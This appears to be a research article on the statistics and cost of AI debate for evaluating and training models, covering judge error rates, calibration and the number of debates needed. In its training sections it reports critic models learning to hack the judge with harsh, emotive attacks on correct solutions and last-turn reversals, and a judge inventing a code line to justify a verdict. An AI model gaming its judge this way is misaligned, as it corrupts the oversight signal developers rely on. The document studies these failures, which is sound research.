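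The error is easier to see in very small samples. If a model wins 19 of 20 debates, the usual interval, which relies on a normal approximation, runs from 85% to 105%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. If it wins all 20, the interval has no width, which implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. Both are easy to compute, and for 20 wins out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%. In the simulations, normal-approximation intervals were still too narrow for small samples after correcting for related questions.

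### Ruling out rare failures

Some evaluations look for failures that should almost never happen, such as an AI agent deleting a user's files without permission. The evaluator may then see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent debates is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

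*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Bounding the failure rate below 1% takes about 300 debates without a failure, below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one failure appears, the 1% bound takes about 470 debates.

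When a drug trial records no case of a particular side effect, regulators require companies to use the same rule to estimate how common the effect could still be, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule applies separately to each subgroup, so an evaluator who wants the 1% bound for each of ten kinds of task needs 3,000 debates in total.

At 20 cents each, 30,000 debates cost $6,000. With a specialist judge, they cost about $305,000. Tests for rare failures often involve long agent transcripts, which make debates more expensive. At $15 for each debate about a million-token transcript, 3,000 debates cost $45,000 and 30,000 cost $450,000.

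In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to existing safety tests. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is enough to bound the failure rate below 1%, but is still compatible with a rate of 0.57%. A developer's claim to have halved a failure rate of 0.1% needs even more evidence. A perfect score on 520 requests multiplies the odds that the rate is still 0.1%, rather than 0.05%, by only 0.77. Cutting those odds by a factor of ten would take about 4,600 requests with no failures.

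A model can be so reliable that even a large evaluation finds no failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some combinations of model and question template produced no failures in 100,000 runs when the model's answer was the majority of eight attempts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on their failure rate. Demonstrating 99.999% reliability, or "five nines", would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

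Searching for failures can take far fewer tests than waiting for them to appear at random. Kaur gives an invented example of a test that exposes an unsafe model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. Passing this test once is as informative as about 4,400 clean results on ordinary requests in the halving example. This is a reason to use debaters, or other models, to look for situations in which a model fails. But the evaluator must know both percentages, and learning them requires models already known to be safe or unsafe.

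### What a real debate experiment could detect

We can test these formulas on the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The proposer and critic were copies of one model. After the proposer gave an answer and both made further speeches, a weaker model judged the answer. The baseline was open consultancy. Hidden tests or an exact solution determined which answers were correct.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge mainly by macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines the share of the judge's acceptances that are right with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for incorrect answers. It gives a low score to a judge who accepts everything, even if most answers are correct. A commenter objected that the measure could also favour debate simply because debate makes the judge's verdicts more balanced. In reply, the researchers published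 plain accuracy figures in their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which they updated in June 2026.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, points (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
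| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |

Debate helped in the same three pairings on both measures, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result, though the gain is smaller in plain accuracy.

The precision is about what the formulas predict. If a judge is right 80% of the time, Wang's rule gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.6 points for 976 programming problems and about 10 points for 120 logic puzzles. For the two code pairings that showed no gain, Elasky and colleagues calculated minimum detectable effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1. They conclude that debate did not help by more than about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

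The logic results are much less precise. Their margins are 8 to 10 points of macro-F1, so the experiment could reliably detect only gains of 12 to 14 points. The gains it found, 14.0 and 15.7, are only slightly larger, so they may well be overestimates for the reason Card and colleagues give. The experiment would usually have missed a real gain of 5 points. The intervals may also be slightly too narrow. Elasky and colleagues computed them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the original questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found that this method understates the uncertainty of F1 scores in small samples.

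More debates would narrow these confidence intervals, but the intervals only cover uncertainty from which questions were sampled. They don't cover choices the experimenter made once and applied to all 976 questions, such as the judge's instructions and size. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points, well below the bottom of its confidence interval, because consultancy improved while debate hardly changed. When they kept the original instructions but used a judge as large as the debaters, the gain fell to 3.3 points.

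Elasky and colleagues also offer a hypothesis about when debate helps. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the argument instead of checking it. The sample for this hypothesis is five pairings rather than 976 problems.

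The June update added between 721 and 745 mathematics problems for each of three pairings. Debate beat consultancy in two of them, including the gpt-oss pairing, which had shown no gain on code. But the gpt-oss pairing's judge did no better after a full debate (0.746) than when it saw only the proposed answer (0.750). Debate beat consultancy there because consultancy's one-sided defence lowered the judge's score to 0.682.

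The finding that rebuttals add nothing measurable is more precise than the comparison with consultancy, because debates with and without rebuttals are so similar. In the three successful pairings from the original study, the judge reached the same verdict in both formats on 94% to 99% of questions. If the verdicts differ on 6% of questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 2 points of accuracy for the programming problems and 6 points for the logic puzzles. An evaluator using similar programming problems can therefore drop the rebuttals with little risk to accuracy, but the evidence for dropping them on the logic puzzles is weaker.

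## How many more does it need when the judge makes mistakes?

A judge can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. In the code experiment where Elasky and colleagues found the largest gain from debate, the proposer answered 74% of the problems correctly. After a full debate, the judge accepted 95% of the correct answers but also 33% of the wrong ones, so it accepted 79% of all answers. Running more debates would give a more precise estimate of this acceptance rate, but would not bring it closer to the proposer's actual accuracy of 74%. An evaluator has to correct for the judge's errors, which increases the number of debates needed.

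### Random noise and systematic error

Some errors are random. An AI judge may accept an answer on one run and reject it on the next, and repeated votes average these errors out. Other errors recur on every run because the judge relies on false information or cannot follow a certain kind of argument, and repeated votes don't correct them.

The table shows how much a majority vote helps three imaginary judges. Each judge is right 70% of the time on a single vote.

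| Source of the errors | 1 vote | 3 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 70% | 78% | 90% |
| Always wrong on a fifth of debates, random on the rest | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| All systematic | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An evaluator can measure random noise by repeating the measurement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them was noise. Most of the noise came from the model's answers rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. But the study tested only two small models, on questions about their behaviour rather than in debates.

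Repetition cannot reveal a systematic error, because the judge gives the same wrong verdict each time. To detect one, the evaluator needs questions with known answers. The judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for those answers. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which the program handled zero correctly, based on a line of code that did not exist, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

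### Correcting for the judge's error rates

As before, *p* is the share of answers that are correct. Let *q* be the share that the judge accepts. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Accepted answers are a mixture of correct and wrong ones, so

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Youden's index, *J*, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Solving for *p* gives

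*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / *J*

In the code experiment, specificity was 0.67 and *J* was 0.62, so the corrected estimate is (0.79 + 0.67 − 1) / 0.62, or 74%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test makes errors.

Dividing by *J* also magnifies the sampling error:

standard error = √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*) / *J*

The number of debates needed therefore grows by a factor of about 1/*J*². The table gives the number needed for a margin of 3 points when the judge is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers. The costs use the earlier estimate of 20 cents per debate between frontier models.

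| *J* | 1/*J*² | Debates if *p* = 50% | Cost if *p* = 50% | Debates if *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,070 | $210 | 385 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 2,960 | $590 | 2,280 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 6,670 | $1,330 | 5,990 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 26,700 | $5,300 | 26,000 |

The 1/*J*² rule is exact in the 50% column but underestimates the number of debates needed for very accurate models. At 90% accuracy, a judge with *J* = 0.6 requires about six times as many debates as a perfect judge, because its errors pull the acceptance rate towards 50%, where sampling noise is greatest.

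Plain accuracy is a bad way to choose a judge. When most answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has high accuracy, even though its *J* is 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using the average of sensitivity and specificity instead. This average equals (1 + *J*)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as *J*.

The rule also determines how many votes per debate are worth buying. At the assumed frontier rates, the debaters cost 16 cents per debate and each vote costs 3.6 cents. If the 70% judge's errors are all random, matching the precision of one perfectly judged debate costs $1.25 with one vote per debate and 75 cents with nine. If the judge is instead always wrong on a fifth of debates, three votes per debate is the cheapest of the three options, at 95 cents, and nine votes cost $1.36, which is more than one vote costs.

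### Comparing two models

When an evaluator compares two models, part of the judge's bias cancels. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the difference between their acceptance rates is *J* times the true difference. The evaluator can then tell which model is better without knowing *J*, but will understate the gap. Kaplan similarly argues that a constant bias cancels when an evaluator tests a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

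In the earlier example based on Wang's data, detecting a 3-point difference between two models with about 50% accuracy took 2,180 questions, or 4,360 debates. With *J* = 0.6 and independent judge errors on the two answers, it takes about 9,900 questions and 19,900 debates. The number rises 4.6-fold instead of 2.8-fold because the judge's errors also weaken the correlation that makes paired questions efficient.

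Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can reverse a ranking. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) scored models on a multiple-choice test using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the key. They compared Claude Sonnet with hypothetical versions of it with wrong answers corrected. The better versions ranked lower because a model loses a point when it corrects a mistake it shares with the judge.

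They also prove that a judge who agrees with the truth on a share *r* of a model's answers can still overstate or understate that model's score by as much as 1 − *r*. Ranking models that differ by two percentage points would therefore require the judge to be right on more than 99% of each model's answers, unless the evaluator knows more about the judge's errors.

### The cost of calibration

The correction requires sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator estimates from a calibration set of answers already known to be correct or wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula that includes this uncertainty. With *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, it is

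variance ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₀] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of debates in the evaluation, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set. Adding debates shrinks only the first term. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer, the model is right half the time, and the calibration set contains 200 answers of each kind. The margin then cannot fall below 6.5 points, however many debates are added.

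The labels can be expensive to collect, because the evaluator does not know in advance which answers are wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the evaluator must check about 2,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones. At $10 per check, that costs $20,000, far more than the debates.

A very small calibration set can make the correction useless. If the true *J* is 0.2 and the evaluator has 20 answers of each kind, the estimate of *J* is zero or negative about one time in ten. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with standard methods, or about 30% with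 answers also grouped by the judge's confidence. It helps most when labels are scarce, but it still needs them.

The answer key can be wrong too. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, and their automated check flagged problems in 57% of them, mostly ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. In an earlier experiment on the original tasks, the judge appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They attribute the increase to errors in the tasks, but an evaluator who estimated the judge's error rate from this answer key would have attributed it to debate.

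A calibration also goes out of date. The judge's error rates may change when the questions become harder or the debaters become more persuasive. Training against the judge can also change them, because it rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's mistakes (judge hacking).

### Rare failures

False alarms raise the required number of debates especially sharply when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. *J* is 0.85, so the 1/*J*² rule gives 1.4 times as many debates as a perfect judge would need, which is far too low.

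The judge flags 5% of answers if none are bad and 5.85% if 1% are. A one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about 4,300 debates to tell these rates apart with 80% power. In that many debates, the judge would flag about 252 answers if 1% were bad and 215 if none were. With a perfect judge, a single flag would prove that failures occur, and 160 debates would give an 80% chance of seeing one if 1% of answers were bad.

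The 4,300 figure assumes the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. If the evaluator estimates the 5% false-alarm rate from 1,000 good answers, the estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.85-point difference the test must detect. With equal numbers of debates and known good answers for calibration, the test needs about 8,300 of each.

Using the judge as a filter is much cheaper if a specialist can confirm whether the answers it flags are bad. About 180 debates give an 80% chance of flagging at least one bad answer, and the judge would flag about ten answers in all. The debates would cost $36 and the ten checks about $100, compared with $860 for 4,300 debates. A confirmed bad answer shows that failures occur, but to estimate how often, the evaluator also needs to know how many bad answers the judge misses.

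### How good are real judges?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison of human and AI judges, with 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the wider topic.

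Individual human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by each person's confidence, gave the best result, raising accuracy to 65.3%, though from a higher starting point of 45.8%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The table shows mixed results for AI judges without planted beliefs. Because each choice is between a true and a false statement, *J* is about twice the accuracy minus 1.

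| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *J* after | 1/*J*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.15 | 43 |
| Several people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.31 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −0.05 | No usable signal |

Debate improved human judgement, but the number of debates needed depends on the judge's accuracy after debate, not on how much it improved. For a 3-point margin, single human judges would need to give about 46,000 verdicts, which would cost $138,000 at $3 each. Weighted voting in groups of three would need about 11,400 group verdicts, or 34,000 individual verdicts, and would cost about $103,000. Claude Sonnet 4 would need only about 3,200 debates, even though it became less accurate after debate.

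These figures probably understate how well people judge and overstate how well models do. The researchers chose human judges so that many began with false beliefs, while the models had probably seen the facts during training. The human estimate is also imprecise. The percentages are consistent with about 92 participants, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%. An evaluator would need 8 or 9 times as many debates as with a perfect judge if human accuracy were 67%, and at 47% the verdicts would be no better than guesses.

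Using only confident verdicts may help a little. Across the debate and discussion groups, human accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75% among the 27.6% of verdicts with the highest confidence. After allowing for the discarded verdicts, the multiplier falls from about 20 to 14. But people may be more confident about easier questions, so the remaining sample may not represent the original set.

Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, whether they voted or discussed the debate. In the voting experiments, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and in half of the panels the researchers gave most of the judges a false belief. A majority vote doesn't correct an error that most of the judges share, so these experiments are weak evidence about panels whose members make different mistakes.

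The 75,000 model verdicts also contain less evidence than 75,000 independent verdicts would, because they cover only 200 debates, with about 375 verdicts on each. Those debates were made from 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, with each pair argued in two orders. If verdicts on the same debate have a correlation of just 0.1, the whole set contains as much evidence as about 1,950 independent verdicts. Debates on a new topic would give more evidence about how the results generalise than thousands of extra verdicts on the existing topics.

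### When debate repays its price

A more accurate judge needs fewer debates, so a protocol that costs more per question can still be cheaper overall. If debate raises *J* from *J*<sub>plain</sub> to *J*<sub>debate</sub>, it saves money when

(*J*<sub>debate</sub> / *J*<sub>plain</sub>)² > price of debate / price of the plain protocol

In Elasky and colleagues' most favourable code pairing, macro-F1 was 0.69 for consultancy and 0.83 for debate. Macro-F1 equals accuracy if half the answers are correct and the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well. Under those assumptions, *J* is 0.38 for consultancy and 0.66 for debate, so debate breaks even when it costs about three times as much as consultancy.

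The actual classes were unbalanced, and the judge was much better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues published enough error counts and prices to check all five pairings. In the table, the saving is the number of consultancies that give the same precision as one debate, calculated with the full formula with *q*(1 − *q*).

| Debater and judge | *J*, consultancy | *J*, debate | Saving | Price ratio | Debate cheaper? |
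|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 2.4 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 2.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.9 | 2.2 | No |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 1.5 | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.1 | 1.5 | No |

Debate improved the judge in three pairings but paid for itself in only two of them. The Gemini and Opus figures come from about 120 puzzles each, so the Gemini result could easily reverse. The prices leave out the cost of the proposer's answer, which both protocols need. Including it would bring the price ratio closer to 1 and favour debate.

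Dropping the rebuttals makes a bigger difference. In all three pairings where debate helped, a debate with a single critique cost less than a full consultancy and gave a more accurate verdict. For the first pairing in the table, a 3-point margin would cost about $150 with consultancy, $108 with full debate and $36 with a single critique, excluding answers and calibration. Showing the judge only the answer is the cheapest protocol per question, but it would cost about $98 in total because it needs 6,100 questions instead of 1,700.

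The advantage of debate also depends on what it is compared with. With Elasky and colleagues' simpler judge instructions, the break-even price ratio fell from 3 to about 1.6, just below the actual ratio of 1.7. With a judge as large as the debaters, it fell to 1.2. An evaluator should therefore try better instructions and a stronger judge before paying for full debates. More one-sided argument is not a good substitute for a critic, since a second consultant made no measurable difference in one pairing and made the judge worse in another.

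### How many human labels can a judge replace?

The correction formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors, but the same labels also show directly how often the model is right. Prediction-powered inference uses them for both. The evaluator averages the judge's verdicts on many answers, then corrects that average by the average difference between the verdict and the human label on a smaller random sample. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are weakly related to the truth.

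For judges who give yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased method using a random sample can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This limit applies to methods that don't model how the judge's errors depend on the question.

The table compares the costs for a model that is right half the time and a margin of 3 points. A reliable human label costs $10 and a judged debate costs 20 cents.

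| Method | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1,070 labels, $10,700 | 1,070 labels, $10,700 |
| Correction formula | 2,230 labels, 19,700 debates, $26,300 | 740 labels, 8,700 debates, $9,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 755 labels, 4,000 debates, $8,400 | 460 labels, 4,300 debates, $5,400 |

With the 80% judge, labeling the answers directly is better than running debates and applying the correction formula. The combined method saves money with either judge, but human labels still make up most of the cost.

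Dorner and colleagues' main theorem limits how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels when the model it evaluates is at least as capable as the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most one half. The number of human labels needed then falls by at most half, however many verdicts the evaluator collects. In their experiments with yes-or-no scores on a knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, it fell by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7B.

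Choi and colleagues ask when the correction formula is cheaper than direct labelling. If a human label costs *c*<sub>H</sub> and an automated judgement costs *c*<sub>L</sub>, the condition is

(√*A* + √(*D* × *c*<sub>L</sub>/*c*<sub>H</sub>))² < *p*(1 − *p*)

*A* = [*p*√(*Se*(1 − *Se*)) + (1 − *p*)√(*Sp*(1 − *Sp*))]² / *J*²

*D* = *q*(1 − *q*) / *J*²

*A* measures the uncertainty from calibration, and *D* measures the uncertainty from the automated verdicts. The test doesn't depend on the desired margin, so a judge that fails it for a rough estimate also fails it for a precise one. If the model is right half the time and the judge is free, the judge passes only if it is right more than 85% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers.

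They had eight models judge one another's answers, without debate. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. These results are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers for calibration. However, some of the pairings that failed could still save labels with prediction-powered inference.

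Debate might relax these limits, because the theorem does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and a critic who points to a specific error is meant to make checking that easy. In the first code pairing, Elasky and colleagues' error counts imply that consultancy could reduce the number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.2, and full debate by at most 1.8. For the Gemini pairing, the maximum is 1.6 with consultancy and 3.2 with full debate, again based on only 120 puzzles.

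## How many judged debates does a training run consume?

A training run needs new debates at every step, because each update changes the model and the old debates no longer show what it would do. The total is

judged debates = questions per step × debates per question × number of steps

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many debates a given margin requires, but a developer can't do the same for a training run, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps a model will need before it stops improving. The best guide is the number of debates developers have used in practice.

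### A run of 51,200 debates

The small team that trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics ran eight debates on each of 64 questions per step, which comes to 512 debates per step and 51,200 over 100 steps. The team estimated the cost at $2.50 per step, or about $250 for the run. Two steps use 1,024 debates, almost as many as an evaluation with a perfect judge and a 3-point margin.

The team left the eight debates per question out of its first cost estimates. The algorithm needs them because it scores each solution against the average for the same question. If the judge accepts six of eight solutions, the algorithm makes those six more likely and the other two less likely. A single debate per question wouldn't show whether the judge accepted a solution because it was good or because the problem was easy.

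The team compared four ways of rewarding the proposer. One scored the proposer's answer against the known solution, and another let the judge read the proposer's work without a critique. The other two used debates, one with a single critique and one with a critique followed by a reply from each side. The judge was either a copy of Qwen3-30B or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the small judge, both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on known answers. With the stronger judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge was almost always right to begin with.

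The critic, however, learned to win by attacking every solution. It called even correct ones incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly accepted these criticisms. In the longer format, the critic learned to approve the solution in its first critique and attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The small judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly.

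The scoring method may explain why the proposer kept improving while its judge got worse. If harsh critiques lower the acceptance rate of correct solutions from 80% to 30%, and that of wrong ones from 20% to 10%, a correct solution still scores above average, though by a smaller margin. This training signal would disappear only if the judge rejected everything.

These results are preliminary. The team ran each method with one random seed and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic. The problems may also have been too easy. Kenton and colleagues argue that the model could already solve most of them, and think the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for that reason.

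### The Google DeepMind runs

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
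|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

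Comparing peak accuracies also understates debate's practical advantage. Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's scores kept rising, but with debate it levelled off. The researchers could find the peak because they had an answer key. A developer training without a critic or an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, and might end up with a much worse model than the table suggests.

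The study does not report the number of steps or the batch size, so nobody outside Google DeepMind can calculate how many debates it used. It does describe three things that raise the total.

Only half of the debates train the proposer, whereas every debate in the Qwen run trained both players. For each question, the algorithm picks one turn at random, generates any earlier turns once, and samples several versions of the chosen turn. It then completes and judges a debate for each version, but trains only on the chosen turn. Training the proposer on 51,200 solutions this way would take about 102,400 judged debates, or 819,200 votes at eight per debate.

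The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was also a quarter of the rate used without a critic, to keep the two players stable. If progress were proportional to the learning rate, debate would need four times as many steps. Kenton and colleagues confirm that debate took more steps to reach its peak, but don't say how many more.

The third cause is not knowing when to stop training. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run, so the remaining 60% of the debates didn't improve it. A developer without an answer key might detect this by testing the current proposer against earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. In the study, these matches suggested that the critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of the run and the proposer after about 40%. The matches require extra debates, but far fewer than they could save.

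Freezing the critic would let every debate train the proposer, but it is unclear whether this works. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training the critic is essential. They also report contrary evidence from Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiments, in which critiques improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

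A trained critic may learn to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in early runs without a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, although the critic still used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. A short limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Finding the limits took trial and error, and each failed trial uses debates that are not included in the final run's count.

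### Storing debates and using them again

An earlier experiment needed fewer debates because it did not generate a new batch for every update. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to argue about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had not read.

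To make the pairs, one debater gave two versions of its opening speech, then two versions of its second speech after each opening. This produced four complete debates and three pairs of speeches to compare. Arnesen and colleagues did this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which comes to 10,016 judged debates. They repeated the process once with the partly trained model and then trained on both sets together, so the whole experiment used about 20,000 judged debates.

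After training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training a consultant the same way brought no such gain. Because the experimenters assigned each debater a side, the result shows that the model became a more helpful debater, but not that its own answers improved. Much of debate's benefit seems to come from letting the judge see both sides. When two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn ones, so a similar experiment could probably use shorter, cheaper debates.

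### How many rollouts does a large run use?

Companies have not published a debate training run at the scale of their main models, but some publish the size of their ordinary reinforcement learning runs. If a developer replaced each rollout in such a run with a debate, the run would need as many debates as it had rollouts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives full figures for one training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts.

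Newer runs use much larger batches. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a main training stage with 8,192 rollouts per step. NVIDIA then trained several specialist models, called teachers, and merged their skills into one model. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), each step used 7,040 to 12,000 rollouts, and runs lasted thousands of steps.

| Run | Rollouts per step | Steps | Total |
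|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B debate training | 512 | 100 | 51,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, main stage | 8,192 | 120 | 980,000 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, reasoning teacher | 4,096 | 80 | 330,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1, every thousand steps | 7,040 to 12,000 | 1,000 | 7 to 12 million |

These totals leave out the rollouts used to filter problems. Microsoft AI first sampled 16 answers to each problem and dropped the problem if the model got almost all or almost none of them right, since such problems teach little. A developer who filtered problems this way for debate training would have to run and judge 16 debates on each one before deciding whether to keep it.

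But a developer would not need a debate for every rollout. R1-Zero trained only on problems with checkable answers, so it needed no judge. The final training stage of R1, DeepSeek's main model, lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general requests without checkable answers. If the batch size was still 512, debate could have replaced the reward for at most about 205,000 rollouts. The number will be larger for developers who want to train models on research, writing and other work that no program can check. A reasonable estimate for a large run today is therefore a few hundred thousand to several million debates.

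People could not judge that many debates. At $3 per verdict, human judges would cost about $154,000 for the Qwen run, which otherwise costs $250. For 5.3 million debates, they would cost about $16 million and, at nine minutes per verdict, take about 800,000 hours, or 400 years of full-time work for one person.

### What debate adds to the bill

The added cost of debate is the difference between the cost of a debate training run and the cost of a run with an AI judge but no critic. The developer pays for the proposer's answers, the judge's votes and the weight updates in both.

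At the prices used earlier, a rollout in the Qwen run costs about 0.16 cents without a critic and 0.60 cents with a full debate, counting one vote and the gradient in both cases. Over 51,200 rollouts, the totals are about $80 and $310, so debate adds $230. Debate costs nearly four times as much because the proposer's answer takes up only two of the six pieces of text in the debate.

In a large reasoning run, an answer can take tens of thousands of tokens, and the cost that debate adds depends on how long the critic reasons. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero at $202,000, or about 4 cents per rollout. A critic would add about $20,000 if it cost a tenth as much as the proposer, or $202,000 if it reasoned at the same length. Eight votes per debate from a mid-sized judge, at 0.06 cents per vote, would add about $26,000.

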